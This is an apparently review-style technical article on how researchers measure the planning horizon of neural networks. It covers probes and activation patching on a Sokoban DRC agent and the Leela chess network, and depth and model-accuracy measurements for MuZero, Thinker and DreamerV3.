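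Suppose the channel for "right" is active on the square where a box stands. A forward kernel activates the same channel one square to the right, and repeating this extends the route away from the box. A backward kernel extends the route backward from a target, activating "right" on the square to the left of each previous square. Other kernels pass activation between the channels for different directions so that the route can turn. Negative activation from walls and targets stops the route from continuing past them.

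Information moves at most one square per layer, including diagonally, so the nine layers in each environment step can carry it at most nine squares. This is enough to cross the 8 × 8 playing area, whose opposite corners are seven diagonal moves apart. The whole-board average that the network feeds back into its layers spreads some information faster, but it conveys exact routes poorly.

Routes grow much more slowly than this limit. On a 20 × 20 level, the activations extended 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps, or about two squares per step from each end. The rate on the corridor levels seems to be of a similar order of magnitude, but those measurements come from another trained agent and mainly concern the path the agent walks, so close agreement would be a coincidence. A winding route takes longer to form than a straight one between the same two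 points because the kernels have to follow it around the walls.

The network also settles on a route through competition between channels for different directions, which inhibit each other on the same square so that the strongest suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at the first tick with similar strength. Over the next two steps, the slightly stronger route took over and the other disappeared. Only the channels for pushes in the near future compete this way, so the network can keep a later plan for a square that it will first use for something else.

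The network doesn't always choose the shortest route. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still to fill. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the longer route and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect first, so this usually works well.

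Extension and settling therefore happen within the same few steps, and a probe score averaged over the board will combine them.

### Networks without memory

Thinking steps have no effect on the ResNet because it has no memory. Its plan forms across the layers within a single pass. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer, and the probes' scores rose through the early layers and peaked within the first four.

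The ResNet's decoded plan gets neither longer nor more accurate as an episode goes on, even though fewer pushes are left to predict. Having fewer pushes left might make the probe's task easier even if the plan were no better, but since it did not raise the ResNet's scores, it probably doesn't explain much of the DRC's improvement.

In a network that makes a single pass, layers take the place of ticks. Leela's policy network also makes a single pass, and probes on it likewise become more accurate in later layers. A researcher can run a DRC for more ticks than usual, but a ResNet has a fixed number of layers, so its probe accuracy across layers shows how the plan forms but doesn't show what the network could do with more time.

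### Pacing

The DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which gives it extra computation time. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that training encourages it, despite the penalty for each step, because the network can improve its plan before an irreversible push.

Several of their experiments support this. Most of the 13,702 cycles they recorded on medium levels began in the first five steps, when a mistake can do the most damage. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. When the agent was about to walk in a circle, the researchers instead made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as before for at least the next 30 steps, so it usually needed the extra time rather than the walk itself.

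The researchers also trained new versions of the agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more often these agents did so, while the total time they spent in cycles, including standing still, stayed roughly constant. Some cycles seem accidental, since thinking time did not remove all of them.

The probe results are for hard levels and compare steps in cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes.

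| Measurement | Cycles | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Average gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Average growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent's plan is worse when the agent starts to pace in cycles, and the plan improves about 60% faster during the pacing. On medium levels, the plan gained 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 at other times.

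The low starting score is the more convincing result, because we would expect it if the agent paces when its plan is poor. The faster improvement is harder to interpret, because a plan with an F1 of 51.1% has 48.9 points left to gain, while one with 68.1% has 31.9. Dividing the gain per step by the points left gives 2.0% for cycles and 1.9% for other steps. By this rough calculation, the plan improves at almost the same relative rate whether or not the agent is pacing, and it gains more points during cycles because it starts from a lower score.

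The difference in plan growth has a similar complication. When the agent pushes a box, the square the box leaves usually drops out of the plan, because that push is no longer in the future. This happens only outside cycles. If the agent pushed a box on one in three steps outside cycles, the lost squares would account for about half of the 0.66-square difference per step. Researchers could correct for this by adding completed pushes back to the count.

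Both complications are consistent with the idea that the agent paces to gain time. Pacing can be worthwhile even if planning doesn't speed up, because it delays the next push while planning continues at its usual rate. But pacing does not make the two groups equal. At an advantage of 0.36 points per step, closing the initial gap of 17 points would take about 47 steps. The levels on which the agent paces probably remain harder for it, or harder to decode, after it stops pacing.

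Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 was 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for a probe that always answered "yes". The agent may therefore have learned to delay when its plan is unfinished, without clearly representing that it is in a cycle.

### When more time does not help

The success rate of DRC(3,3) on medium levels drops slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, which suggests that the network's plan does not keep growing with every tick. The agent solves one larger, human-designed level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but not with 32 or more, while another such level needs 128 steps. On most sets of these larger levels, two to four steps help somewhat, and further steps add nothing. No amount of thinking helps on zig-zag levels that are too large for the agent.

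Extra thinking time can also make a successful solution less efficient. On one medium level, the agent took a longer route after six thinking steps than it did without them, but on another, six thinking steps removed a lot of walking back and forth.

The decoded plan may be unstable. Bush and colleagues ran their network on levels with the agent removed from the board. The probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the whole plan faded after many steps. These levels were unlike anything in training, so the plan may not fade on normal ones. But a long run of identical observations is also unusual for the network, which might explain why its success rate eventually falls. A study should therefore measure the horizon over a range of thinking times rather than assume that the longest gives the best estimate.

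Taufeeque and colleagues also compared thinking time with A*, the search algorithm they used to find optimal solutions. A* keeps a list of positions it could explore and always expands the one with the lowest estimated total number of steps, counting those already taken and those still needed. The researchers estimated the steps still needed by adding up the distances from each box to its nearest target. The number of positions A* expands shows how much work this kind of search must do to solve a level.

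That number did not correlate with how many thinking steps the DRC needed, although the researchers mention a weak correlation towards one end of the range in a figure caption. They also found no representation of the values of competing plans. They conclude, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best.

The A* comparison is evidence against a search that resembles A*, but only weak evidence against search in general. A* expands positions one at a time, and a level with many possible orders for the boxes can require a huge number of expansions. The DRC extends routes from several boxes and targets at once, so its thinking time should depend more on the length of the routes and on how often it has to abandon one. Consistent with this, levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions.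 Taufeeque and colleagues later found competition between routes in the network's weights, and this competition is closer to a choice between plans than anything their earlier probes had revealed.

### How the benefit appears during training

Bush and colleagues took the versions of their agent saved during the first 50 million training steps and tested each on 1,000 medium levels, with and without five thinking steps. They counted the levels that each version solved only with the thinking steps. The versions that gained the most levels also had the highest probe scores, and their decoded plans tended to improve the most between the 1st and 15th ticks.

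This is consistent with the agent using the decoded plan when it thinks. But many things improve early in training, and any two of them will tend to correlate across saved versions of the agent. The link between levels gained and improvement over the 15 ticks is somewhat stronger evidence than the link between levels gained and the overall probe score, because it concerns what happens during the thinking steps.

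The mechanism for settling on a route appears very early in training. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, the channels for different directions did not tend to suppress each other during the first 10 million training steps. The full pattern was in place by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. Most of the benefit from thinking time, measured as the difference in success between eight thinking steps and none, arose within the first 70 million training steps.

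After that, the benefit on hard levels grew a little more until about 200 million steps and then held steady, while on medium levels it slowly declined. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent gets better at judging when to think on medium levels. If so, forcing it to wait adds less because it already takes the time it needs. A small benefit from thinking steps can therefore mean that an agent plans very little, or that it has learned to finish planning before it acts. Comparing probe scores at its first irreversible push, with and without thinking time, would help distinguish these explanations.

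## Measuring look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network makes a single pass for each position, so its computation time is fixed. The original network also takes recent positions as input, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to play equally well from the current position alone, and Cruz used the same version. This makes a fair floor easier to find than in Sokoban, because a probe can't use information the network has kept about earlier moves.

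### Counting the moves

Chess players usually count a move by White and the reply by Black as one move. In the papers on Leela, a "move" is a ply, or one move by one player. The first move is the one the network is choosing, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next move. If the lag is counted from the move being chosen, the third move has a lag of 2.

| Move in the line | Lag in plies | The player's own later decisions |
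|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd | 2 | 1 |
| 5th | 4 | 2 |
| 7th | 6 | 3 |

Researchers count the same look-ahead distance differently. Jenner and colleagues describe the third move as "two turns into the future". *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which repeated their experiments, describes a mate in two as requiring a single step of look-ahead, though checkmate comes on the third ply. Cruz reports that the network processes information "up to seven moves ahead", by which he means the seventh ply of the line. That is six turns ahead by Jenner and colleagues' count, and the player's fourth move in the usual chess count.

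Look-ahead to the seventh ply in chess isn't directly comparable to look-ahead of 50 steps in Sokoban. The seventh ply is only the player's third decision after the current one, but many Sokoban steps are just walking towards a box, and the agent has no opponent whose replies it must consider.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning move and comes with a principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They ran Leela and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, on these puzzles and kept the ones that met three conditions:

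- Leela gives each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at least 50%.
- The weaker network gives none of those moves more than 10%.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve their results. Cruz reuses this set but reports different thresholds: 5% for the weaker network's probability of the first move and 70% for the reply.

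### A probe modelled on an attention head

An attention head is a part of a transformer that, in Leela, lets each square of the board take in information from other squares. It computes a weight for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Jenner and colleagues noticed that in head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), the weight linking the target square of the first move (the square where the piece lands) to that of the third was often large. In 29.8% of puzzles, it was the largest of all 4,096. They therefore built a probe with the same mathematical form.

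The probe starts from *t*₁, the target square of the first move, which the researchers take from Leela's own output. It gives every square *y* the score

*score*(*y*) = (*U h_y*) · (*V h_t₁*) + *c*,

where *h_y* is the list of 768 activations on square *y*, *U* and *V* are learned matrices that reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and *c* is a learned constant. A softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the square with the highest one is the predicted target of the third move. A second probe of the same form then starts from this predicted square and predicts which square the piece will come from.

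Each of the two probes has about 49,000 parameters, roughly 300 times as many as the one-square probe for Sokoban. But each score depends on only two squares, so the probe can't work out a line of play by combining information from across the board. The network must already have brought the relevant information to those squares.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. On a randomly initialised copy of the network, the same kind of probe reached 15%. (The paper's abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for the whole move, but the results section gives it for the target square, so accuracy for the whole move may be slightly lower.)

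Random guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, so 15% is a fairly high score for an untrained network. Its activations still contain the positions of the pieces, and its input for each square lists the other squares that some piece could reach from there. With 15% as the baseline, the corrected score is (0.92 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or 0.91. The probe on the trained network therefore makes about 90% fewer errors than the probe on the untrained one.

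This experiment tests only one lag, so it shows that the decodable horizon on these puzzles is at least 2 plies but doesn't show where it ends.

### How the selection affects the score

The 92% accuracy applies to positions where the third move is unusually easy to predict by looking ahead. If the opponent has two equally good replies that call for different follow-ups, a probe can be expected to predict the third move at most half the time, however far ahead the network looks. Requiring an obvious reply removes most of these positions.

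The labels also come from the principal variation, not from games that Leela played. If Leela planned a different third move, a probe that correctly decoded that move would be marked wrong. The 50% requirement removes such cases by ensuring that Leela would play all of the player's moves in the line. This requirement is reasonable for testing whether the network ever looks ahead, but it excludes positions where the network looks ahead and gets the answer wrong.

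Sandmann and colleagues dropped part of this condition. Using the same filters, they collected 8,648 puzzles whose solution appears in the network's middle layers but not in its final output. Probes predicted the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy on these puzzles, compared with 90% on 23,601 solved ones. Probes on untrained networks also did worse on the unsolved puzzles, so the trained network doesn't account for all of the 11-point gap. The unsolved puzzles are also highly selected, because Leela had to give the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played, so the gap could be much larger on ordinary positions.

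The filters also change which tactics the puzzles contain. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. This usually means that the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues found stronger results on these puzzles than on the others. Suppose the probe were right on 94% of the same-square puzzles. It would then have to be right on about 82% of the rest to average 92%, and on the original mix of puzzles it would average only 88%. (The 94% is invented.)

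Removing puzzles that the weaker network can solve probably has the opposite effect. It leaves fewer positions where one can predict the line from simple features of the board, so the third move should be harder to predict without look-ahead, and the floor should be lower.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the measurement to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In his labels, the first target square is numbered 1, and each new square gets the next number. In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The target squares are g6, g6 and h4, so the label is 112. If all three moves had landed on different squares, the label would have been 123.

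For lines of type 1123456, the accuracy of Cruz's probes fell as the move got further away. The probe for the seventh move was only slightly better than one on a randomly initialised network. For type 12345, accuracy generally peaked at layer 13. On the seven-ply lines, accuracy fell sharply at the last layer. Cruz suggests that at this layer the network needs information about the next move more than about later ones.

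If any detectable advantage over the floor is enough, the network's horizon extends to the seventh move, which makes it at least 6 plies. The seventh move would fail a stricter criterion that required probes on the activations to make far fewer errors than the floor.

The seventh move also gets a harder test than the third. Cruz had only about 2,200 seven-ply puzzles, a tenth as many as in the main set, and had to relax the filters to get that many. He required Leela to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves, but not to the fifth or seventh, and did not require an obvious reply. Some of the seventh moves used as labels may therefore be ones Leela would not play. If he trained the seventh-move probe only on these puzzles, it may also have had too few examples for its tens of thousands of parameters. Either problem would make accuracy fall with lag even if the network represented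 all the moves equally well. Researchers could separate these effects by scoring every lag on a single set of seven-ply puzzles in which Leela finds all of the player's moves.

The curve is also uneven. On lines of type 12345, the fourth move was harder to decode than the fifth. Cruz suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The puzzles could also cause the dip, because a losing player often has several equally bad replies and the principal variation lists only one. If the same fifth move wins against all of these replies, it is easier to predict than the fourth. Separate curves for the player's moves and the opponent's would make sense, because a dip at the fourth move on a combined curve could end the horizon at the third, even if the fifth passed the threshold.

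### Which future squares affect the choice

Both studies use activation patching to test whether the network uses information about later moves. Researchers change one detail of a position, for example by adding a pawn, so that the correct move no longer works. They run the network on both versions, then copy the activations for one square at one layer from the altered version into the original. They measure how much this lowers the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that move.

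Jenner and colleagues wanted to test what Leela does that a simpler network can't, so they chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela but hardly affected the weaker network. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched each of the other squares, except the altered square and the target of the first move. The largest effect among these 61 squares averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

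The important square is the altered square in early layers, the target of the third move in middle layers, and the target of the first move in late layers. Attention head L12H12 seems to be part of the link between these two target squares. When the researchers set the single weight between them to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. But on puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect, so the head may do something else in those puzzles.

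The network's playing strength also improves sharply around these layers. Sandmann and colleagues passed each layer's activations through the final output stage and had the resulting players compete. The rating rose only from 993 to 1,117 between layers 5 and 11, then reached 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. This timing is consistent with information about later moves reaching the decision late. But the last layers do many other things, so look-ahead may not be what causes the improvement.

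Another experiment suggests that the network looks ahead past the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. They used only puzzles whose lines continue past the third move, and in 60% of these the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

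### Different horizons for different positions

Cruz found that the effect of patching the fifth move's square depends on the type of line, even though the lag is always 4 plies:

| Type | What happens after the second move | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the third move, and the player then moves elsewhere | strong |
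| 11234 | The fourth and fifth moves each go to a new square | moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | weak |

The third move follows the same order, with the strongest effect in type 112, a weaker one in 123 and the weakest in 122. For the seventh move, all the effects are small and the order only partly holds. The effect in 11233 may be weak because the last move captures a piece that has just arrived, and the network may not need to work out that capture before playing the first move.

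L12H12 behaves similarly. In lines of type 11223, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. In type 11233, it mostly links the third to the first. It matters most in three-ply puzzles of type 112, while no single head has a strong effect in types 122 and 123. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a pattern of moves wherever it occurs in the line, rather than to a fixed distance. Some types, such as 12334 and 12344, don't fit this explanation.

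L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't, mainly longer ones. Testing only L12H12 could therefore make the network seem to look less far ahead in non-mating positions, where it is partly using a different head.

The same network can thus have a causal horizon of 4 plies or more in one position and only about 2 in another. An average over all puzzles would depend on how many sacrifices and mates they contained, and would be a poor guide to any particular position. Reporting the horizon for each type of line, along with the number of puzzles, is more useful. Cruz analyzed only types with at least 50 puzzles, which excludes many of the possible seven-ply types.

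These differences also bear on whether the network is looking ahead at all. A sacrifice followed by an attack elsewhere is a standard tactic, and a network might have learned to recognise the whole sequence. In the online exchange *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, one participant places Leela in the middle of a spectrum between simple pattern recognition and a very general algorithm. The other replies that the spectrum runs from memorised patterns to patterns built out of general circuits, so both ends are pattern recognition. Cruz's results support general circuits over memorised sequences, because the same head is used at several distances. As he acknowledges, they don't settle whether to call the result planning.

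### The opponent's moves

Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where they differed from the squares of the player's moves. The network's horizon therefore includes the opponent's replies when measured by probes, but seems to contain only the player's own moves when measured by patching.

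The network may not use the information. Alternatively, Jenner and colleagues suggest that patching may remove the opponent's best reply from the network's calculation without lowering the probability of the correct first move, because that move would work at least as well against a weaker reply.

Patching also has an effect only if the activations differ between the two versions of the position. In the knight and rook puzzle, an alteration might stop the rook from giving mate but leave the pawn's capture of the knight as the natural reply. The activations for the reply could then be nearly the same in both versions, so copying them would change little. A better test of the reply would alter the position so that the opponent answers the same first move differently. Cruz adds that patching one square at a time can miss information that the network spreads over several squares.

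Probes for the principal variation are also limited because they decode only one line. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela was undecided between two first moves. In many of them, patching the third-move square of one line made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to represent the continuations of both lines. A probe trained on one line would miss the other or count it as an error, so a low score can mean that the network is comparing two lines rather than that its look-ahead is short.

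### Other chess and Go networks

Later studies of chess networks have mostly measured things other than accuracy by ply. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with sparse features, each responding to something specific, such as a square that a bishop can reach. They traced which features supported each candidate move and found that the pathways for different moves run largely in parallel. This agrees with Cruz's finding that L12H12 handles two competing lines separately.

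They also describe a position where White can give checkmate immediately. BT4 gives the mating move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it puts too much weight on a defensive concern about another pawn. A network with a long horizon in some positions can therefore still miss an immediate win.

Two papers examine chess transformers that can play at different skill levels. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) compares its result to the finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But deeper layers add computation that the network could use to judge the current position better rather than to look more plies ahead. Probing for the third, fifth and seventh moves at each skill level would test directly whether look-ahead increases with skill. *Playing Dumb* (2026) distinguishes the chess concepts that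 a probe can decode from those the network uses to choose its move, a distinction that also applies to the opponent's replies.

In 2023, Du studied how the Go network Leela Zero reads ladders, sequences in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Du compared the predictions of different layers only by how much they diverged. Ladders would suit a horizon measurement well because nearly every move is forced and a ladder can run across the whole board. Researchers could therefore lengthen the line a few plies at a time while keeping the tactic the same. This is hard to do with chess puzzles, because a longer line usually involves a different combination of captures and threats.

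## Checking the method on agents that plan with an explicit model

Nobody knows the true planning horizon of the Sokoban and chess networks, so researchers can't check a probe's estimate against it. For an agent that searches with an explicit model, the program can record how many moves ahead the search went before each decision. If a probe's estimates matched those records, giving 5 for a 5-move search and 10 for a 10-move search, researchers would have more reason to trust it on agents whose planning depth they can't record.

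### What counts as depth

MuZero starts a new search before every move, with its current internal state as the root of a tree, and runs a fixed number of simulations. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *π*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average return the search has found through move *a*, *π*(*a*) is the probability the policy network gives that move, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of tries across all moves from that position. The factor *c* grows slowly with *N*. When a simulation reaches an untried move, the search adds the model's predicted state to the tree and updates the averages along the path back to the root.

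The depth of a tree like this can be measured in more than one way. Suppose, in an invented example, that a search runs 12 simulations and tries three moves, A, B and C. Under A it adds a single line of five states, at depths 1 to 5. Under B it adds six states, one at depth 1, three at depth 2 and two at depth 3. Under C it adds one state at depth 1. The longest branch has 5 moves, and the average depth of the new states is 29/12, or about 2.4. The agent will most likely play B, which the search tried most often and whose longest line has 3 moves. A probe that returned 3 would match the depth of the plan the agent follows but not that of the longest branch, which starts with a move the agent will probably reject.

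Depth also grows much more slowly than the number of simulations. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average tree depth reaches 15 with 400 simulations in 9 × 9 Go and in Gomoku (five-in-a-row), but reaching an average depth of 30 takes more than 10,000 simulations. In the video game Pong, 50 simulations are enough for an average depth of 15. Some of the logged depth is also not real look-ahead. MuZero's model is not given the rules, so the Gomoku trees contain stones placed on occupied points and moves made after a player has won. These positions become more common near the end of a game and in larger trees, and researchers should exclude them when measuring depth.

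Thinker learns how to search instead of following a fixed rule like MuZero's. Before each real action, it tries out actions in a learned model, and its network receives a summary of the results. According to *Thinker* (2023), this summary covers the root and the current position in the tree, the return of the current imagined line, and the best return found so far. The program can log the length of every imagined line, which ranges from 0 to a maximum *L* that the programmer sets.

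Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 imagines future steps only during training. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes its model as having a recurrent state *h_t*, which depends on the previous state and action, and a random part *z_t*, which an encoder computes from *h_t* and the current observation. A dynamics predictor predicts *z_t* from *h_t* alone, so the model can continue without observations. DreamerV3 trains its policy and value estimate entirely on these imagined sequences. As in MuZero's search, a value estimate covers the rewards beyond the last imagined step. When DreamerV3 acts, the trained policy picks an action directly from the current state, so its search depth is zero even if the imagined training sequences are 15 steps long.

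| Agent | When it uses the model | What the program can record |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | before each move, and to produce training targets | longest branch, average depth, most-visited line |
| Thinker | before each real action | length of every imagined line, up to *L* |
| DreamerV3 | in training only | length of the imagined training sequences |

MuZero and Thinker can therefore provide a known depth for each decision, and DreamerV3 can't.

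### Predicting the next five actions

The closest thing to a test of the method on such agents comes from Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly. The DRC plans implicitly, without a separate model. IMPALA is an actor-critic agent that has no model and shows no sign of planning. For each agent, they trained a deep network to predict what the agent would do, first from the current state and action alone and then with some of the agent's inner computation as an extra input:

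- for MuZero, the most-visited line of its search
- for Thinker, all of its imagined lines
- for the DRC, the hidden states of its recurrent layers
- for IMPALA, the activations of its last convolutional layer.

The predictor had two tasks. In action prediction, it predicted the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In event prediction, it predicted whether the agent would step on a blue tile within five steps. The researchers measured accuracy on the first task and F1 on the second, using levels held out from training.

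The inner states of the two explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker, significantly improved accuracy on the five actions. The DRC's hidden states improved it moderately, and IMPALA's activations barely improved it. Chung and colleagues consider these results consistent with how much each type of agent plans.

The ranking is plausible, but the inputs differ in form as well as content. MuZero's most-visited line is already an ordered list of actions, which is what the predictor has to produce, so the predictor could do well by copying it. The DRC seems to store its plan by square, so the predictor has to find the agent on the board and trace its route. An agent that stores its plan this way could therefore score lower than MuZero even if it planned just as far. The MuZero result also isn't a probe result in the usual sense, because the researchers gave the predictor the plan itself rather than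 network activations that might contain it.

The explicit planners' inner states again helped predict the event, but those of the DRC and IMPALA did not. Chung and colleagues suggest that these two agents ignore the blue tile. A list of planned moves shows whether an agent will cross the tile even if the tile is irrelevant to the agent. Probes can also decode which squares the DRC will step on, but its plan seems to contain little about timing, and the event has a five-step deadline.

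Chung and colleagues compared predictions from agents' inner states with predictions from simulations. They trained a separate world model, ran the DRC or IMPALA agent inside it, and gave the predictor the simulated sequences. When the world model was accurate, this worked better than reading the inner states of the explicit planners. It worked even for IMPALA, which has no plan. An observer can therefore predict an agent's next five actions well even if the agent chooses each one only when it reaches that step, so predictability alone doesn't show that the agent has looked ahead.

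The simulation depends on how accurate the model is. When the researchers made the model smaller, added randomness to the environment, or hid part of the state from the agent, prediction from inner states generally held up better than simulation for actions, but the results for the event were more mixed. They explain that an explicit planner learns to act with its own imperfect model and can adapt to its errors, while the DRC and IMPALA have never had to handle a faulty simulation. An error in the simulated board can lead one of these agents to take an action it would not take on the real board, after which the simulated and real sequences diverge.

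The study fixed the look-ahead at five steps, so it has no accuracy curve and can't show where prediction would have failed. It also didn't compare the scores with how deep each search went.

### How far ahead the model stays accurate

A search can go 30 moves deep in a model that is reliable for only five. Guei and colleagues checked MuZero for this mismatch by training a decoder alongside the agent to turn its internal states back into pictures of the game. They then started from a real position, advanced the model by the moves actually played, and compared the decoded picture with the real one after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps, though training had advanced the model only five steps.

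In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate after a few steps but blurred by step 20. Decoding was less accurate in the three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, especially for small moving objects. Only the sequences decoded after five steps of unrolling stayed close to the real ones. This is consistent with the number of steps unrolled in training, but Atari images are also harder to reconstruct. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when given a state computed directly from the real screen, so a missing ball at step 20 isn't evidence that the unrolled state no longer represents it. To separate decoding errors from unrolling errors, Guei and colleagues decoded each moment both from the unrolled state and from the state the network computes from the real screen.

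Unlike a probe, the decoder took part in the agent's training and pushed it to keep visual detail that an ordinary MuZero might discard. Agents with a decoder played about as well as those without one, but the decoded pictures may show a more faithful model than MuZero normally learns.

MuZero's model is trained to predict only rewards, values and moves, not images. To measure its accuracy, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared the discounted sum of the real rewards over a sequence of *h* actions with the sum of the rewards that the model predicted. They tested 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, looking up to 10 steps ahead, and 20 agents on Breakout, looking up to 5 steps ahead. The error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily with *h*, even for the agent's own behaviour.

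Some of that growth in error would occur even if the model's predictions were equally accurate at every step. If every predicted reward were too high by 0.01, the error in the sum would be 0.01 after one step and nearly 0.10 after ten. Measuring the error at each step separately would show whether the predictions get worse further ahead.

More important for a probe study, He and colleagues compared every possible short action sequence and found that the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The search failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout when they made it ignore the policy network's preferences and replaced its value estimates with random continuations. Those preferences normally keep the search on sequences that the model predicts more accurately. A claim that a model is "accurate to depth 5" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether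 it covers all sequences or only those the agent favours.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) extended such measurements to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. TD-MPC2 learns from reward, as DreamerV3 does, but doesn't reconstruct its observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own internal states, and a separate planner uses its model. The researchers encoded a starting observation, advanced the model by *H* recorded actions, and compared the predicted state with the encoder's state for the real sequence. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is the share of the variance in the real encoded states that the predictions explain, so a perfect model scores 100% at every *H*.

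These are some of their results for swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart:

| System and input | Consistency at 10 steps | Consistency at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, exact physical state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, exact physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, exact physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
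| LeWM, one image plus velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned nearly the same reward whether its model explained 83% or 5% of the variance after 30 steps (only 0.6 seconds of simulated time). When the agents saw only images, consistency after 10 steps was 63.8% for DreamerV3 and 29.6% for TD-MPC2. To find out how TD-MPC2 managed with such a poor model, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and values and propose actions, and planned with the model alone. Agents with accurate models did as well as before, but those that used images to control a pole on a cart or a simple pendulum did much worse, so they had been relying on the removed parts.

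A random policy generated the test sequences so that they would cover many states. MuZero's model is more accurate on actions the agent would choose, so these scores may understate how well DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 predict the consequences of their own behaviour. Repeating the measurement on each agent's own episodes would settle this.

Probes of the current state would miss most of these failures. In a simulated example, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to a model's transitions but left its encoding intact. The reward fell, but probes still decoded the state perfectly. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found the same in trained systems. Success rates on a block-pushing task ranged from 49.3% to 92.7% across four versions of a world model, yet the scores of linear probes for the state, the action and the goal differed by less than 0.03. In *What Do World Models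 Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) decoded the ball's horizontal position in the current frame of Breakout from the model IRIS with an *R*² of 0.85. A high score on the current state shows that the model has a good starting point for prediction, but not how far ahead it can predict.

### How much of the search affects the move

Even an accurate search may not change the agent's move. Hamrick and colleagues got their good results with two-step planning from agents that searched only during training and acted on the policy network alone at test time. These results show that shallow searches are often enough to train a good policy, but not how deep a search has to go to change a particular move.

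A different comparison bears on that more directly. Hamrick and colleagues measured the scores of full MuZero and of a version that used search throughout training but not in the test:

| Task | With search in the test | Without search in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, levels solved | 97% | 85% |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board, games won | 72% | 40% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 620 | 203 |
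| Ms. Pacman | 45,347 | 41,960 |
| Hero (an Atari game) | 29,917 | 29,970 |

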